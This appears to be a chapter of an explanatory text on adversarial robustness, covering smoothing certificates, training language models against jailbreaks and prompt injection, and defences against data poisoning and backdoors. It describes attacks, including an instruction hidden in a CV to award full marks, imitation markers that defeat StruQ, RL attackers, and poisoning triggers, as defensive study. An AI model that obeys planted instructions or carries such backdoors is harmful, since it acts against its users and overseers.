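The gap of about one point between the leader and the ordinary classifier on RobustBench understates the accuracy lost to hardening, because that ordinary classifier is a much smaller network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 hardened models from the ranking with suitable undefended ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the hardened models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models of the same or a similar design, and 12.0 points less accurate than the best ordinary model, which scores 99.5%. For about half of all the models, Bunzel found no published figure for the exact design and used one for a related design. Leaving these out widens the first gap only slightly, to 7.9 points.

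The loss of accuracy is larger on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of photographs as CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes, the average gap to a similar design is 17.5 points, or 14.0 counting only exact matches. The top CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench classifies 75.22% of unaltered images correctly and 42.67% under AutoAttack.

Designers have some control over the trade-off. One RobustBench entry combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one and achieves 95.19% on unaltered images and 69.71% against the best known attack. Compared with the leader, it is four points lower on robustness and 1.5 points higher on ordinary accuracy. However, reducing ordinary accuracy does not always improve robustness. Wu and colleagues varied how much weight their training gave to resisting attacks. Raising the weight from 2 to 6 reduced ordinary accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%, and accuracy under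 AutoAttack also fell slightly.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. RobustBench's leading hardened model scores 5.8 points lower than the best ordinary model on normal images and, assuming the ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong, 73.7 points higher on attacked ones. If all errors are equally harmful, the hardened model is the better choice only when more than about 7% of images are attacks. Few systems face attacks that often, so the case for hardening usually has to be that a successful attack does far more damage than an ordinary error.

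### A proof made from noise

However well a model survives AutoAttack, a stronger attack may exist. Ruling this out means reasoning about every picture within the limit, and for large networks nobody can do the calculation directly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, developed a way around this that treats the network as a black box. It builds a new classifier $g$ from any existing classifier $f$:

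$$g(x) = \text{the class that } f \text{ most often returns for } x + \varepsilon$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ is a random amount added to each colour value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. In practice, the program makes many noisy copies of the picture, classifies each one with $f$ and takes the majority vote. The noise is much larger than the attacker's change and masks it. The designers first train $f$ on noisy pictures, because ordinary training doesn't include them.

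The resulting guarantee uses a different distance, ℓ2, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Many tiny changes therefore add up, and a large change to one value is allowed if the rest stay almost the same.

Suppose there are two classes, and $f$ classifies a share $p$ of the noisy copies as "horse", with $p$ above one half, and the rest as "ship". The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the input, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by a distance $\|\delta\|$. The proof has to show how many votes "horse" could lose. Since it assumes nothing about $f$ except $p$, it must cover the worst classifier consistent with this vote. Cohen and colleagues show that this classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, with "horse" on the near side and "ship" on the far side.

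Along that direction, the noise follows an ordinary bell curve. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse. For the near side to contain a share $p$ of the copies, the boundary must lie at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the original picture. After the attack, the share of votes for "horse" is at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

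This stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|$ is smaller than the certified radius, $R = \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, so the radius is about 0.64. An attack of length 0.3 would leave "horse" with at least 75% of the votes, while one of length 0.64 could cause a tie.

On a colour scale of 0 to 255, a certified radius of 0.64 covers a change of 163 to one colour value, or of 16 to each of 100 values. If the attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture equally, it covers only about 3 each. The attack that RobustBench uses can change every value by 8, a distance of about 1.7, so this certificate would not cover the full attack.

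The guarantee holds for a network of any size or design. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone. The guarantee means only that the winner of the vote stays the same, which is of little use if the winner is wrong. Certified accuracy therefore counts only images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and whose radius is large enough.

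Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly, so the program estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and set the estimate low enough that the stated radius had at most a 0.1% chance of being too large. If the estimate was one half or less, the program gave no answer. On a single graphics card, certifying one picture took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

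A vote among 100 copies took only 0.15 seconds, but it gives no radius. Even with a change within the certified radius, an attacker can bring the vote so close to a tie that the program often abstains, though the attacker still can't choose the answer.

The 2019 results for ImageNet show what the guarantee cost in accuracy. For each radius, the table gives the noise level that worked best.

| Radius | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and certified at this radius | Noise level σ |
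|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

More noise increases the radius for a given vote, but it also hides details that $f$ needs to recognise the picture. Taking more samples helps only partly. Even if all 100,000 copies received the same label, the certified radius would be at most about four times $\sigma$.

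### Attacks outside the certified distance

Suppose an attacker puts a sticker on a road sign. In a photograph of the sign, the sticker covers a square of 20 by 20 pixels and changes each of the 1,200 colour values by 100. The length of this change is about 13.6, more than four times the largest radius in the table. A driver would still read the sign correctly, but the model might not. The certificate would remain valid even if the model misread the sign, because it does not cover changes of this size.

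Rotating a picture causes the same problem without adding anything to it. Turning a photograph by a few degrees moves every edge, so many pixels switch from light to dark, although a person sees the same object. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) found in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that rotating or shifting pictures fooled the best image classifiers of the time. Colour changes can also fool classifiers. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites an experiment in which changing hue and saturation, but not brightness, cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%, no better than guessing.

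The min-max objective works with any set of changes, so a trainer can include rotations in $S$. Engstrom and colleagues found that adding randomly rotated pictures to the training data helped only a little. Training on the worst rotations and combining the model's answers for several versions of the input helped much more. They also found that gradient methods do not reliably find the worst rotation, so PGD is unsuitable for the inner search. Because three numbers (an angle and two shifts) describe each rotation and shift, a program can try many combinations instead.

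Adversarial training works only for changes the trainer has thought of, and resisting many kinds at once is much harder than resisting one. *Auto-ART* describes an earlier benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When each model faced its most damaging attack, accuracy fell below that of random guessing.

A certificate is most useful when the set of changes it covers is based on what the attacker can do. For example, some malware detectors are monotone: adding content to a file can never lower its score, so an attacker cannot evade them by padding malware with harmless content. For photographs, the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits approximate "looks the same to a person". They exclude the rotated sign, even though it looks the same to a person, and include some of the altered horses that look different.

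### Why text is harder to certify

Text doesn't offer even a rough stand-in for similarity in meaning. Words can't be changed by a small percentage, and the number of changed characters or words is a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed. Adding "not" to an instruction reverses it, while an attacker can rewrite a whole request and still ask for the same thing. A small limit on the number of changes would therefore exclude most jailbreaks, and a large one would include requests that should get a different answer.

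Smoothing also needs a new kind of noise. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) notes that normally distributed noise has no clear meaning for text, and that some parts of a chatbot's input, such as the markers between messages, must stay intact. It proposes randomly deleting parts of the prompt instead. A certificate based on deletions can show that altering a limited number of words will not change the vote. This suits attacks that add a short string to a forbidden request, but a jailbreak that rewrites the whole request would exceed the limit.

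SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and goes by the majority of the model's replies. The formal version of its guarantee appears in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). If each of $N$ copies independently has a probability $\alpha$ of not producing a jailbreak, the defence holds with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

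With ten copies and $\alpha = 0.8$, this comes to 99.4%. With $\alpha = 0.4$, it is only 37%, slightly worse than with a single copy. The formula also holds only if the program can tell whether a reply is a jailbreak.

To calculate $\alpha$ in advance, the proof assumes that the attacker's added string is "$k$-unstable", meaning that it always fails once at least $k$ of its characters change. The proof by Cohen and colleagues needs no such assumption about the attack, because it covers every change within the radius. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that the assumption rarely holds in practice. In tests with two kinds of jailbreak, one that optimises a string and one that rewords the request, success rates fell gradually as more characters changed, instead of dropping to zero. The paper therefore assumes only that an attack fails with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ after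 $k$ changes, and uses measurements from known attacks to calculate the bounds.

This makes the guarantee more realistic, but it now depends on a value of $\varepsilon$ measured in a static test. An adaptive attacker can look for a jailbreak that still works when misspelled, as plain-language requests often do, and the measured $\varepsilon$ would not apply to it. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) claims a guarantee for any language model, including closed commercial ones, and reports empirical success against both established and adaptive attacks. As with SmoothLLM, a guarantee for the vote is only as strong as the grounds for believing that most altered copies of a new jailbreak will fail.

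## Training language models to resist jailbreaks and prompt injection

Nobody can certify a language model against every rewording of an attack, so developers mostly train it to resist attacks and then test the result. This training changes the model's parameters before release. A defender who leaves the parameters alone can instead add a warning to the model's instructions or put a separate filter around it.

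A warning in the prompt is easy to add and can work well against old attacks. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested a warning that told two small open models to refuse harmful requests however the user framed them. On 20 jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate fell from 50% to 10% on one model and from 45% to 5% on the other. These figures are rough because the program that judged the replies counted some refusals as successful attacks. The study also did not measure how many harmless requests the warned models refused. A warning is only text in the same sequence as the attacker's, and adaptive attackers have defeated defences of this kind. Training builds resistance into the model's parameters, which the attacker's text cannot change.

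### Refusal training

Refusal training is the basic defence against jailbreaks. Developers collect forbidden requests, pair each with a refusal and adjust the model to make those refusals more likely. People or another model then usually compare alternative replies, and further training rewards the kind they prefer. The data also include harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse, for example, every question about poisons. This training improves replies to requests like those in the data, but the method relies on the model also refusing the same forbidden requests when they are worded in ways the data don't include.

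Training often fails to make language models resist jailbreaks. Niloy and Rahaman sent 250 prompts to each of seven older open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and used one of them, Microsoft's Phi-4, to judge all the replies. Phi-4 rated 7.7% of replies to plain forbidden requests at least partly harmful, compared with 53.4% when the prompt presented the request as hypothetical and 62.3% when it disguised the request with a code or odd spelling. By the same ratings, Phi-4 itself gave no harmful replies to plain requests but failed on 62% of the disguised ones. The true rates may be much lower, because only 7.1% of replies to disguised requests got the worst rating, and a preliminary check by a human labeller found far less harm than Phi-4 did.

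Niloy and Rahaman cite an earlier analysis that traces jailbreaks to two causes. One is that refusal training fails to generalise. For example, a model may have learned to read ciphers from the web, while its refusal examples were all in plain language. The other is a conflict of objectives, because training also rewards the model for being helpful.

Refusal training does little against prompt injection. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an employer who uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a line in her CV that instructs the model to award full marks. Printing a number is harmless in itself, so training the model to refuse harmful requests doesn't prevent the attack. To resist it, the model has to treat instructions differently depending on where they came from.

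### The instruction hierarchy

The instruction hierarchy, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2024, ranks text by its source. The developer's standing instructions come first, then the user's messages, then tool results such as web pages and emails. Training on examples that contain instructions of different ranks makes the model more likely to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. The method relies on the model learning the general rule and applying it to conflicts unlike those in the training data.

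OpenAI built the hierarchy into its commercial model GPT-4o mini and later into the open model GPT-OSS-20B. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o mini on two sets of language tasks, scored from 0 to 1. Without an attack, it scored 0.71 and 0.73 on the user's tasks. With a standard handwritten injection, it scored 0.68 and 0.75 on the attacker's tasks, about as well as it had done on the user's without an attack. This may not be a fair test of the hierarchy, however. Jia and colleagues describe each prompt as an instruction and data joined together, and if both reached the model in one user message, they had the same rank.

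*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B as an agent, with injections placed in tool results, where the instruction hierarchy should apply. Fixed attacks succeeded in 47% of cases on average. An automated search allowed about 250 attempts per task succeeded on 37 of 40 tasks. The test didn't include a version of the model without hierarchy training, so it doesn't show how much the training helped, but the trained model was clearly still open to attack.

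### StruQ and SecAlign

StruQ, by Chen, Piet and colleagues, aims to separate a language model's instructions from its data, an old remedy in computer security. Early payphones signalled the end of a call with a tone on the same line as the voice, and callers learned to imitate the tone with a toy whistle to make free calls. Telephone companies eventually moved the signals to a separate channel.

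In StruQ, an ordinary program puts reserved markers between the instruction and the data, and deletes any copies of the markers from the data so that an attacker cannot forge them. Training then teaches the model what the markers mean. It starts from a base model, which can only continue text, and uses ordinary examples of instructions and replies along with versions that have a second instruction planted in the data. The correct reply always answers only the first instruction. If $x$ is an input with a planted instruction and $y_w$ the correct reply, the training minimises

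$$-\log p(y_w \mid x),$$

which makes the correct reply as probable as possible. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) describes this as adversarial training adapted to instructions. The planted examples are simple, so the method relies on the model ignoring more elaborate ones too.

In tests by Chen, Piet and colleagues, StruQ cut the success rate of every handwritten attack to below 2%. When one language model repeatedly rewrote injections to attack another, the success rate fell from 97% to 9%. A gradient attack still succeeded 58% of the time, down from 97%.

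Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, attribute this weakness to the training objective. When an image classifier has only ten classes, making the right class more probable makes the wrong ones less so. A language model can write countless replies, and the one the attacker wants may stay fairly probable while the correct one gains. SecAlign therefore also trains on $y_l$, the reply that obeys the planted instruction, and teaches the model to prefer $y_w$. It uses a standard method called direct preference optimisation, which minimises

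$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_0(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the model in training, $p_0$ is the model before this training, $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to the correct reply and less to the attacker's. Nobody has to rate the replies, because a program plants the second instruction, so the original instruction is known to be the legitimate one.

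Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues used SecAlign to train a model on two simple kinds of injection, then tested it on more sophisticated ones. Handwritten attacks never succeeded, optimised attacks mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time, and the model seemed as useful as before. They concluded that the defence generalises to attacks not yet invented.

### What Jia and colleagues found

The original tests of both defences relied mainly on one injected instruction, which told the model to print a fixed phrase. Jia and colleagues used many different injected instructions. They drew both the user's and the attacker's tasks from two benchmarks. One covers seven language tasks, such as summarising and spam detection, and the other contains multiple-choice exam questions. The table gives average scores from 0 to 1, first on the language tasks and then on the exam questions. The first column shows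 scores on the user's tasks without an attack. The other columns show scores on the attacker's tasks, where lower is better for the defender.

| Llama 3 8B with | User's tasks | Handwritten attack | Gradient attack | Gradient attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.65 / 0.45 | 0.52 / 0.46 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.54 / 0.35 | 0.03 / 0.10 | 0.80 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
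| SecAlign | 0.48 / 0.34 | 0.06 / 0.14 | 0.24 / 0.72 | 0.46 / 0.88 |

StruQ and SecAlign both stopped most handwritten injections, and SecAlign resisted gradient attacks better. The adapted attack defeated StruQ completely by imitating the reserved markers with other symbols that the filter lets through. Gradient attacks need white-box access. They are also slow, so Jia and colleagues ran them on only 50 cases from the first benchmark and 25 from the second.

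The hardened models are less useful to every user, attacked or not. StruQ lowered the scores on the user's tasks by 0.11 and 0.10, and SecAlign by 0.17 and 0.11. The original studies missed this because they compared the models' replies with those of a much older model, which the hardened and unhardened models beat about equally often. When Jia and colleagues compared the hardened models directly with the undefended Llama, StruQ's replies won 21.6% of the comparisons and SecAlign's won 36.4%. Equally good models would each win about half.

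Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues later used an improved version of SecAlign to build Meta SecAlign, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They call it more robust than existing industry solutions, but in the study of twelve defences, adaptive attacks succeeded against a Meta SecAlign model 96% of the time. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) built *PIArena*, a common test platform, because so many defences had looked effective at first and later proved weak. *PISmith* (2026) used *PIArena* to test an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning. Across 13 benchmarks, this attacker succeeded against the eight-billion-parameter Meta SecAlign 87% of the time with a single attempt and 100% within ten.

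He and colleagues report a far lower figure for the same eight-billion-parameter model. Their search hijacked it on five of 40 agent tasks, but hijacked the undefended Llama on only seven. The undefended model completed just 40% of ordinary tasks, and the Meta SecAlign version 30%. An agent that often fails at the user's tasks will probably often fail at the attacker's too, so a low attack success rate against it may reflect incompetence as much as robustness.

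### Circuit breakers

The methods described above train a model on the text of its replies. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan et al., 2024) introduced circuit breakers, which instead change the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. Jailbreaks can be worded in endless ways, but the answer the attacker wants may produce similar representations each time. The training disrupts these representations so that the model cannot continue the answer once it has begun.

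The data consist of harmful requests with harmful answers, and of ordinary conversations and refusals that should stay as they are. Let $h_0$ be a representation in the original model and $h_\theta$ the same representation in the model being trained. In simplified form, the training minimises

$$a\,\max\bigl(0, \cos(h_\theta(x_{\text{harm}}), h_0(x_{\text{harm}}))\bigr) + b\,\|h_\theta(x_{\text{ok}}) - h_0(x_{\text{ok}})\|.$$

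The first term pushes the representations of harmful text away from their original direction until they are at right angles to it, and the model then tends to produce nonsense. The second term keeps the representations of ordinary text close to the originals. The weights $a$ and $b$ balance the two terms.

This training needs no example jailbreaks, but it relies on every new jailbreak producing representations like those of the harmful answers in the data. Reinforcement-learning attacks succeeded against circuit breakers in every case in the twelve-defence study, so some harmful answers apparently have different representations. The method also suits prompt injection poorly, because the model may represent forwarding a file in much the same way whether the owner or a stranger asked for it.

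### Training against an attacker that learns

Adversarial training for image classifiers attacks the model in its current state at every step. The nearest equivalent for agents uses two language models, which train in turn by reinforcement learning. One writes injections and earns a reward when the agent carries out the planted task. The other is the agent, which works in a simulated mailbox or shop and earns the reward

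$$r = U(1-A),$$

where $U$ is 1 if it completes the user's task and $A$ is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. Without $U$, the agent could earn full marks by doing nothing. The method relies on the attacking model finding the kinds of injection that real attackers will use.

The attacking model writes several injections for the same task, and training makes it more likely to write those that score above the group's average. If every injection fails, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing, so training can stall once the agent becomes robust.

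According to He and colleagues, developers commonly use a simpler procedure, in which they let an automated attacker practise on an unhardened agent and then train the agent on the injections that work. He and colleagues cite accounts of such work on Google's Gemini, OpenAI's Atlas browser and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1. They give the MAI-Thinking-1 account, from 2026, as an example of reinforcement learning on a mix of attacked and clean tasks. As with images, attacks collected before training may miss the weaknesses of the newly trained model.

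### More attacks and a weaker defence

The collection can also contain too little variety. He et al. ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked the model on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer hijacked it on 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, and tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks on 40 other tasks. The most successful attack hijacked the PISmith-trained copy on 47.5% of tasks and the RL-Hammer-trained copy on 27.5%.

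They repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B and with supervised training, in which the agent learns to repeat the actions it took when there was no injection. They also tested collections made with their own tool, PIPETTE. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack hijacked.

| Agent and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
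| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but in two of those three the gap was only one or two tasks. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the test is also tough. He and colleagues chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on the undefended Qwen3-4B. The results are good evidence that more attacks do not guarantee a better defence, but only weak evidence that they make it worse. For Qwen3-4B, the largest of the three collections, PIPETTE's 8,299 injections, gave the best defence.

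He and colleagues attribute the difference partly to variety. Once an attacking model can fool the agent by claiming the user's task is already finished, it earns the same reward for repeating this trick as for finding a new one. Both older tools encourage variety only in wording, and RL-Hammer's developers found that it met this requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The attacks used to train an agent may therefore be thousands of versions of a few tricks.

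### How PIPETTE rewards new tricks

PIPETTE gives the attacking model a bonus for using a new strategy. For each successful injection, a language model first describes how the text redirects the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. The program converts each description into a list of numbers and looks for a small set of basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce them all:

$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|X - D\Gamma\|^2 + \alpha\|\Gamma\|_1.$$

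The columns of $X$ are the descriptions, the 32 columns of $D$ are the basic strategies, and $\Gamma$ records how much of each strategy goes into each description. The last term keeps most entries of $\Gamma$ at zero, so that a few strategies explain each injection. When a new injection works, another language model grades from 0 to 1 how fully the known strategies explain it, and the bonus is 1 minus the grade. The program rebuilds the set of strategies every 25 training steps, after which a trick that used to be new gets only a small bonus.

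He and colleagues used the same grades to compare how well each tool's collection explained a set of attacks that none of the tools had seen. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's grade levelled off at about 0.20 and PISmith's stopped improving early, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. This supports the variety explanation, but nobody has checked the grades against human judgement. The collections also differ in size and in how the tools sampled them, and He and colleagues do not claim that variety is the only cause. Variety also helps attackers. When *PISmith* trained its attacker on a wider range of tasks, single-attempt success against the smaller Meta SecAlign rose from 87% to 99%.

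The other half of PIPETTE trains the agent. Supervised training on PIPETTE's injections gave the lowest attack success rates, but it cut Llama's completion of ordinary tasks from 40% to 30%. Supervised training on the older tools' injections cut it to about 16%. Reinforcement learning reduced completion less, probably because the agent trained on its own actions. But it gave one score for a whole series of actions, so an agent that ignored the injection and then stopped too early scored zero, the same as one that obeyed the attacker.

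PIPETTE adds more detailed feedback. Earlier work on jailbreaks had found that models resist unfamiliar attacks better if they learn to reason about safety policies before replying. PIPETTE similarly trains the agent to check whether the latest tool result tries to redirect it, and whether each planned action serves the user's task. It also scores every token, or word fragment, that the agent writes. The developer knows where the injection is during training, and can calculate how probable the token $y_j$ would be if someone had told the agent to ignore the injection or to obey it:

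$$r(y_j) = \log\frac{p(y_j \mid \text{context, told to ignore})}{p(y_j \mid \text{context, told to obey})}.$$

Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. With these additions, Qwen3-4B completed 63 of 97 ordinary tasks, up from 60 before any hardening, and Llama completed 40, up from 39.

After PIPETTE training, the search that had hijacked GPT-OSS-20B on 37 of 40 tasks succeeded on four. On the stronger Qwen3.6-27B, its successes fell from 28 tasks to two, compared with 12 for the best rival training method tested on that model. The attacker was fairly weak, because He and colleagues used a model with only four billion parameters to write the injections and gave it no information about PIPETTE. They also trained each agent only once, on attacks against its unhardened version, and acknowledge that this cannot reveal weaknesses the training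 itself creates.

### When the user wants the agent to follow a document

Chen, Piet and colleagues compare StruQ to the fix for SQL injection, in which a database receives commands and data separately. The database's code enforces that separation whatever the data contain. Training examples only give a language model a tendency to keep the two separate, and that tendency can be imprecise. In the attack with imitation markers, symbols that only resembled the real markers helped the attack succeed.

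Strictly separating instructions from data would sometimes be the wrong rule, even if a model learned it perfectly. StruQ trains a model never to act on instructions in the data, so a model that learns this rule well will be less able to help a user who asks it to follow the steps in her landlord's email. Wang and colleagues call such requests context-dependent tasks. Other examples are following a configuration file and choosing between two actions based on what the agent finds.

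The instruction hierarchy is more flexible because it resolves conflicts between instructions instead of banning the lower-ranked ones. PIPETTE's check on planned actions is more precise still. Text the agent reads can supply details for the user's goal but cannot authorise a new goal. For example, if an email from the user's landlord lists a form to complete and a deposit to pay, both steps serve the user's request. If a stranger has added a step that sends the user's other files to an unknown address, the agent can recognise that this step does not serve the request.

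It is still unclear how reliably agents can make this distinction. PIPETTE's practice tasks come from a benchmark that, according to *PISmith*, mixes helpful instructions with other content. But He and colleagues measured the results on two older benchmarks, and Wang and colleagues complain that existing benchmarks mostly leave out tasks with such instructions.

Checking the purpose of each step does not help if the stranger changes only the account number for the deposit, because the user did ask the agent to pay the deposit. The text may contain no sign that the number is false, so the agent would have to compare it with a source that the stranger cannot alter, or ask the user before paying a new account.

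## Protecting training data and model weights

The training methods described so far assume that the developer controls what the model learns and that nobody alters the model afterwards, but neither is certain. A model resists poisoning if attackers who plant examples in its training data cannot make it behave as they choose. It resists tampering if someone who holds its parameters, or weights, cannot remove its safeguards without ruining its abilities. It resists copying if outsiders can neither imitate it through queries nor steal the weights. A model can have any of these properties without the others. For example, a company may guard its weights well but have trained the model on a poisoned web page.

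### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data to poison a model. If that were true, larger models would be safer because they learn from more text. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to create a harmless backdoor that makes the model write gibberish whenever it reads the trigger.

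With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked on models of every size, even though the largest had read over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. The standard training sets for the smallest and largest models had 12 billion and 260 billion tokens, which gives these shares:

$$\frac{420{,}000}{12\ \text{billion}} = 0.0035\% \qquad\qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260\ \text{billion}} = 0.00016\%$$

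If the attacker had needed to poison the same share of the training data for both models, the larger one would have required about 5,400 documents. At 0.1%, the share used in an earlier experiment, it would have required about 155,000. One person could plausibly publish 250 web pages, though getting a developer to include them all may be harder. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution.

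The study provides less evidence about more dangerous backdoors. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a finished chatbot, Llama 3.1 8B, they implanted a backdoor that made it answer harmful requests. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. *SilentCall* (2026) reports the same pattern for backdoors that make an agent issue hidden tool calls, which is closer to an email assistant that secretly forwards the inbox. But fine-tuning data are usually harder for a stranger to reach than the web. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted during initial training survives the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant, or whether complex behaviour takes more poisoned documents. A related backdoor, which switched the model's language from English to German, slowly weakened as they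 continued training on clean text.

### Checking the data

Provenance means knowing where each training example came from and whether anyone has changed it. When a dataset is published as a list of web addresses, the publisher can store a cryptographic fingerprint of each page so that developers who download the page later can detect changes. This stops an attacker who buys an expired domain on the list, but not one who added text to the page before the publisher took the fingerprint.

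Filtering removes suspicious documents based on their content. Discarding some harmless text does little harm, but the filter must find enough of the poison. Since 100 documents were too few in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, a filter that caught 150 of the 250 poisoned documents would probably have stopped the attack. An attacker who expects such a filter can publish 625 documents and still get about 250 through. The gibberish in those documents is easy to spot, but poison for another backdoor may read like normal text. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tested four security scanners on prompts containing its backdoor triggers, and none detected them reliably, partly because some scanners are designed to detect injected instructions rather than slightly odd wording. Souly and colleagues also cite an attack that taught a model its response to a secret prompt without including the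 prompt in the training data.

### Scanning a finished model

A buyer who never sees the training data can still examine the model for trojans. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme called TrojAI on detecting them from 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters. It is fast but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger that activates the trojan, which takes more computation but was arguably more successful.

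*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft, reports the most informative recent test of a scanner for language models. The scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue under 510 different settings. The model often reproduces poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in this output and puts each one in front of ordinary questions. A trigger tends to make the replies more predictable and unlike the normal ones, and the model processes it almost separately from the question. The scanner ranks the strings by these signs and checks whether any of the top ten greatly changes the model's behaviour. It does not need the exact trigger, because part of one often works too.

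The scanner found 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed sentence, a detection rate of 87.8%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two rival scanners on some of the fixed-sentence models, with these detection rates:

| Model | Number of backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
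|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did this badly even though the testers had specified the backdoor's behaviour for it. The original papers on the rival methods had claimed higher rates, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that BAIT had won the language-model track of the TrojAI competition.

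Microsoft's own figures need similar caution. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13 clean models, so the test cannot show that false alarms are rare enough for scanning thousands of models. Bullwinkel and colleagues had also poisoned all but two of the backdoored models themselves. The scanner can search for a trigger without a description of the trigger's effect, but its last step used a different check for each behaviour, including a program that looks for flaws in code. Someone would have to write another check to catch an assistant that forwards mail.

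The way a clean model was trained can also affect whether it triggers a false alarm. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that examines the changes fine-tuning makes to the weights. It wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with smaller adjustments per step than the models used to set the alarm threshold. Correcting for the overall size of the changes removed both errors. Reese and colleagues report that some clean models have accidental weaknesses that behave much like backdoors, and no scanner can easily distinguish these from planted ones.

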